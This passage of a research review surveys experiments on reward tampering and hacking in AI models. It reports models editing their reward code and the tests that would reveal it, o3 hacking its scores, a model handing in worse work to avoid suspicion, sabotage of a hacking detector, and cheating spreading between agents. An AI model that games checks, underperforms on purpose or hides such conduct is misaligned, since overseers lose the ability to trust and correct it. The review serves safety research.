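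The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering shifts the answer to every question by the same amount, which many realistic kinds of tampering would not do. The method also relies on a supervisor who can judge an action's long-term effects.

### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a language model has complete control of its reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one group, the model graded its own answers and received each grade as its reward. In another, it also graded its answers, but an outside measure of quality set the reward. A control group did no grading.

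When the grades Llama gave its own summaries counted toward its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. In the control group, quality was about 0.20. The grades exceeded true quality by about 0.92 when they counted and 0.55 when they didn't, so ordinary overconfidence accounts for more than half of the inflation. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right while still inflating its grades, so a model could learn a task and cheat at the same time.

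The comparison isolates the effect of access well, because the two grading groups differed only in whether the grades counted. But it doesn't show that the models wanted reward. Training rewarded high grades, which made them more likely, and Turner's account of training predicts the same result. The models also didn't have to break into anything. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes more active tampering, in which a coding model that can write to its own evaluator rewrites the test so that wrong answers pass. In that experiment, too, the researchers deliberately gave the model access to the evaluator.

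### From flattery to editing the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether rewarding mild gaming could lead to tampering. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattering users about their politics. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, although they had never trained it to do so.

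The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model without the special training never tampered in 100,000 trials, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This is clear evidence of tampering, and the seven cases of concealment look like a first step towards keeping control of the channel. But the model rarely tampered and usually did the task instead. The training also changed several things at once. It may have made the model care more about its reward, or only taught the model that altering files is an acceptable way to finish a task.

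Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed this experiment among 19 studies of dangerous behaviour. They stress that neither retraining the model not to game the earlier tasks nor training it to be harmless removed the tampering completely. They also note that such an artificial series of tasks may not occur naturally, so the result does not show how readily tampering would arise in ordinary training. They rate the study's evidence as "weakly plausible", meaning that it supports the concern but has important limitations, not that the danger is unlikely.

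### Cheating without special training

By 2025, models were cheating on tasks that nobody had designed to tempt them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that June that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its score in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested that the difference arose partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. If so, access to the scoring code greatly affects how often a model cheats, but the tasks differed in other ways too.

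Most of these cases were hacking, but in some o3 interfered with the measurement of how fast its program ran, which is tampering. It also seemed to know that its users would object, since it answered no all ten times METR asked it afterwards whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, describe similar behaviour in 2026. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that early training versions speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit it. Its card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in worse work because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

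That model didn't tamper with the scoring process, but it gave up some of its score to avoid discovery. A system that wanted only the highest immediate score would have no reason to do that. Cotra predicted this kind of caution in a system that expected people to revise its reward after catching it. We can't tell from one case how often models behave this way, or whether this one cared about reward at all.

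### Permission to hack

Developers might reduce the harm from training that rewards hacking by telling the model that hacking is allowed. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025). They told a model about ways to hack programming tests, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic that were vulnerable to those hacks.

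As the model learned to hack, its behaviour also became worse in areas unrelated to the tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of trials. Such sabotage would weaken the people who guard the reward channel, which is closer to a bid for control than anything in METR's report. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

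The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that presented hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that a model learns it is the sort of system that does wrong when it hacks against instructions, but not when it has permission.

In an experiment at Meta, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on difficult programming problems (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*). The automatic scorer had three loopholes. The instructions ranged from asking the models to use them to forbidding it, but the scorer rewarded their use even when it was forbidden. A stricter scorer, which the models never saw, checked whether their programs worked.

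Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking in all four models but didn't prevent it. Models that hacked despite a prohibition often left the hacking out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate. One model could still identify the loopholes as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. This supports the worry that punishing or forbidding a behaviour that still earns reward may mainly teach a system to hide it.

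Giving a model permission to hack helps reduce the damage that hacking does to its wider behaviour, but it doesn't stop the hacking. A developer who wants honest work still has to fix the scoring. Højmark and colleagues also cite later work in which models generalised badly despite inoculation. Nobody has shown that permission to exploit a loophole would make a model less willing to seize a reward channel it had no permission to touch.

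### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly use AI agents in teams, where agents can copy one another's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed it.

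When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference was largely due to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

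Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat again on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of the others). This gap almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

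In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But behaviour varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Hu and colleagues found that hacks learned in training could also spread to other models. They showed fourteen models programs written by a model that had learned to hack, presented as a teammate's work on different problems. After ten examples, 85% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs were hacks, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5 and less than 1% for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt at a problem failed and it saw the error report, it tried a hack about 25% of the time. Code from models that had only read about the loopholes, or had gone through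 the training without reading about them, caused almost no hacking.

They also worked out when hacks should spread from one group of agents to the next. While hacks are rare, each round of copying multiplies their share of the accepted programs by about

M = kθ/u.

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it hacks when exactly one of them is a hack, and u is the chance that it solves the problem when none are hacks. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, M is 1.25 if agents solve 40% of problems honestly and about 0.63 if they solve 80%. After five rounds, a 1% share of hacks would grow to about 3% in the first case and shrink to about 0.1% in the second. Hacks should therefore spread best on hard problems, and in the experiments they became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on problems the model usually failed.

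Agents that reviewed their own code hacked less, though most still hacked sometimes. When separate AI reviewers checked the code instead, they blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Telling the reviewers that a program had passed the automatic tests made most of them more likely to let a hack through.

The hacking in Vaid's results doesn't require any craving for reward. The models' internal settings stayed fixed, and only what they had seen changed. An accepted cheat showed an agent a method that worked and suggested that the cheat would be tolerated. In the earlier model of earning and taking, that raises the agent's estimate of its chance of success, p, and weakens its other motives against cheating, c, while its craving, w, stays the same. When many agents use the same reward channel, one successful break-in could therefore make further attempts more likely, even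 if whoever guards the channel catches the culprit.

### Craving and access in the same experiment

To test whether craving reward makes an agent easier to control or more likely to seize the reward, researchers would have to vary the strength of the craving and the ease of seizing the reward independently. Metoyer's experiments with small agents come closest. Some of the agents could reset their simulated needs at will, and Metoyer also varied how fast those needs grew and the penalty for each reset. The table shows how often the agents used the reset under two versions of the learning algorithm. An agent acting at random would have used it on 14.3% of steps.

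| Growth of needs per step | Steps spent on resets, first version | Steps spent on resets, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | 27.0% | 18.9% |

Agents whose needs grew faster tampered more often in both versions. Faster growth also makes each reset more valuable, so this result doesn't by itself show that stronger craving increases tampering. On a simplified grid, the best plan used one reset when needs grew slowly and two when they grew quickly. The comparison is closer to varying how deprived the agents are than how much they care about meeting their needs.

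Metoyer also varied the weight that training gave to relieving needs, which is closer to w, but only in agents without the reset. Those agents could still hack by dropping a key and picking it up again. Halving the weight reduced the share of runs with this hack from 7 in 10 to 3 in 10, but a later set of runs did not support the prediction that a greater weight would lead to more hacking. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which makes the agents less patient, left the share at 7 in 10.

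Penalizing each reset had a much clearer effect. A penalty of 0.1 brought a full recovery, while a penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs only from 1 in 20 to 3 in 20. But Metoyer tried these penalties only on agents with slowly growing needs, so we can't tell from the results whether hungrier agents would need a larger penalty to stop them.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a collapse like the one Metoyer found, but with a different internal reward. Agents succeeded in all 20 runs without a reset, but in only 4 of 20 with one. The agents that had a reset used it on 7.9% of steps, less often than chance. They had failed to learn the task and showed little sign of having chosen tampering over it.

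The language-model experiments vary access, training, instructions or examples, but none varies craving and access independently. Højmark and colleagues found that models trained to hack follow their grader's wishes more closely. This shows that training models to hack can increase reward-seeking, but not whether reward-seeking increases tampering. In most of these experiments, failed attempts had little consequence for the system, so they provide almost no evidence about well-guarded reward channels, where the earlier model predicts that craving makes an agent more obedient. No system had to defend a channel it had captured against people trying to take it back.

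Researchers already have most of what they need for a better test. They could take early and late checkpoints of one model, measure how strongly each follows its grader, and give both the same work with an editable score file. They would then vary the chance of being caught and end all further reward for any checkpoint caught tampering. Because later checkpoints are usually more skilled, the researchers would also have to tell each one to edit the file and compare how often it succeeded. Otherwise, more tampering by the late checkpoint might reflect greater ability rather than a stronger desire for reward.
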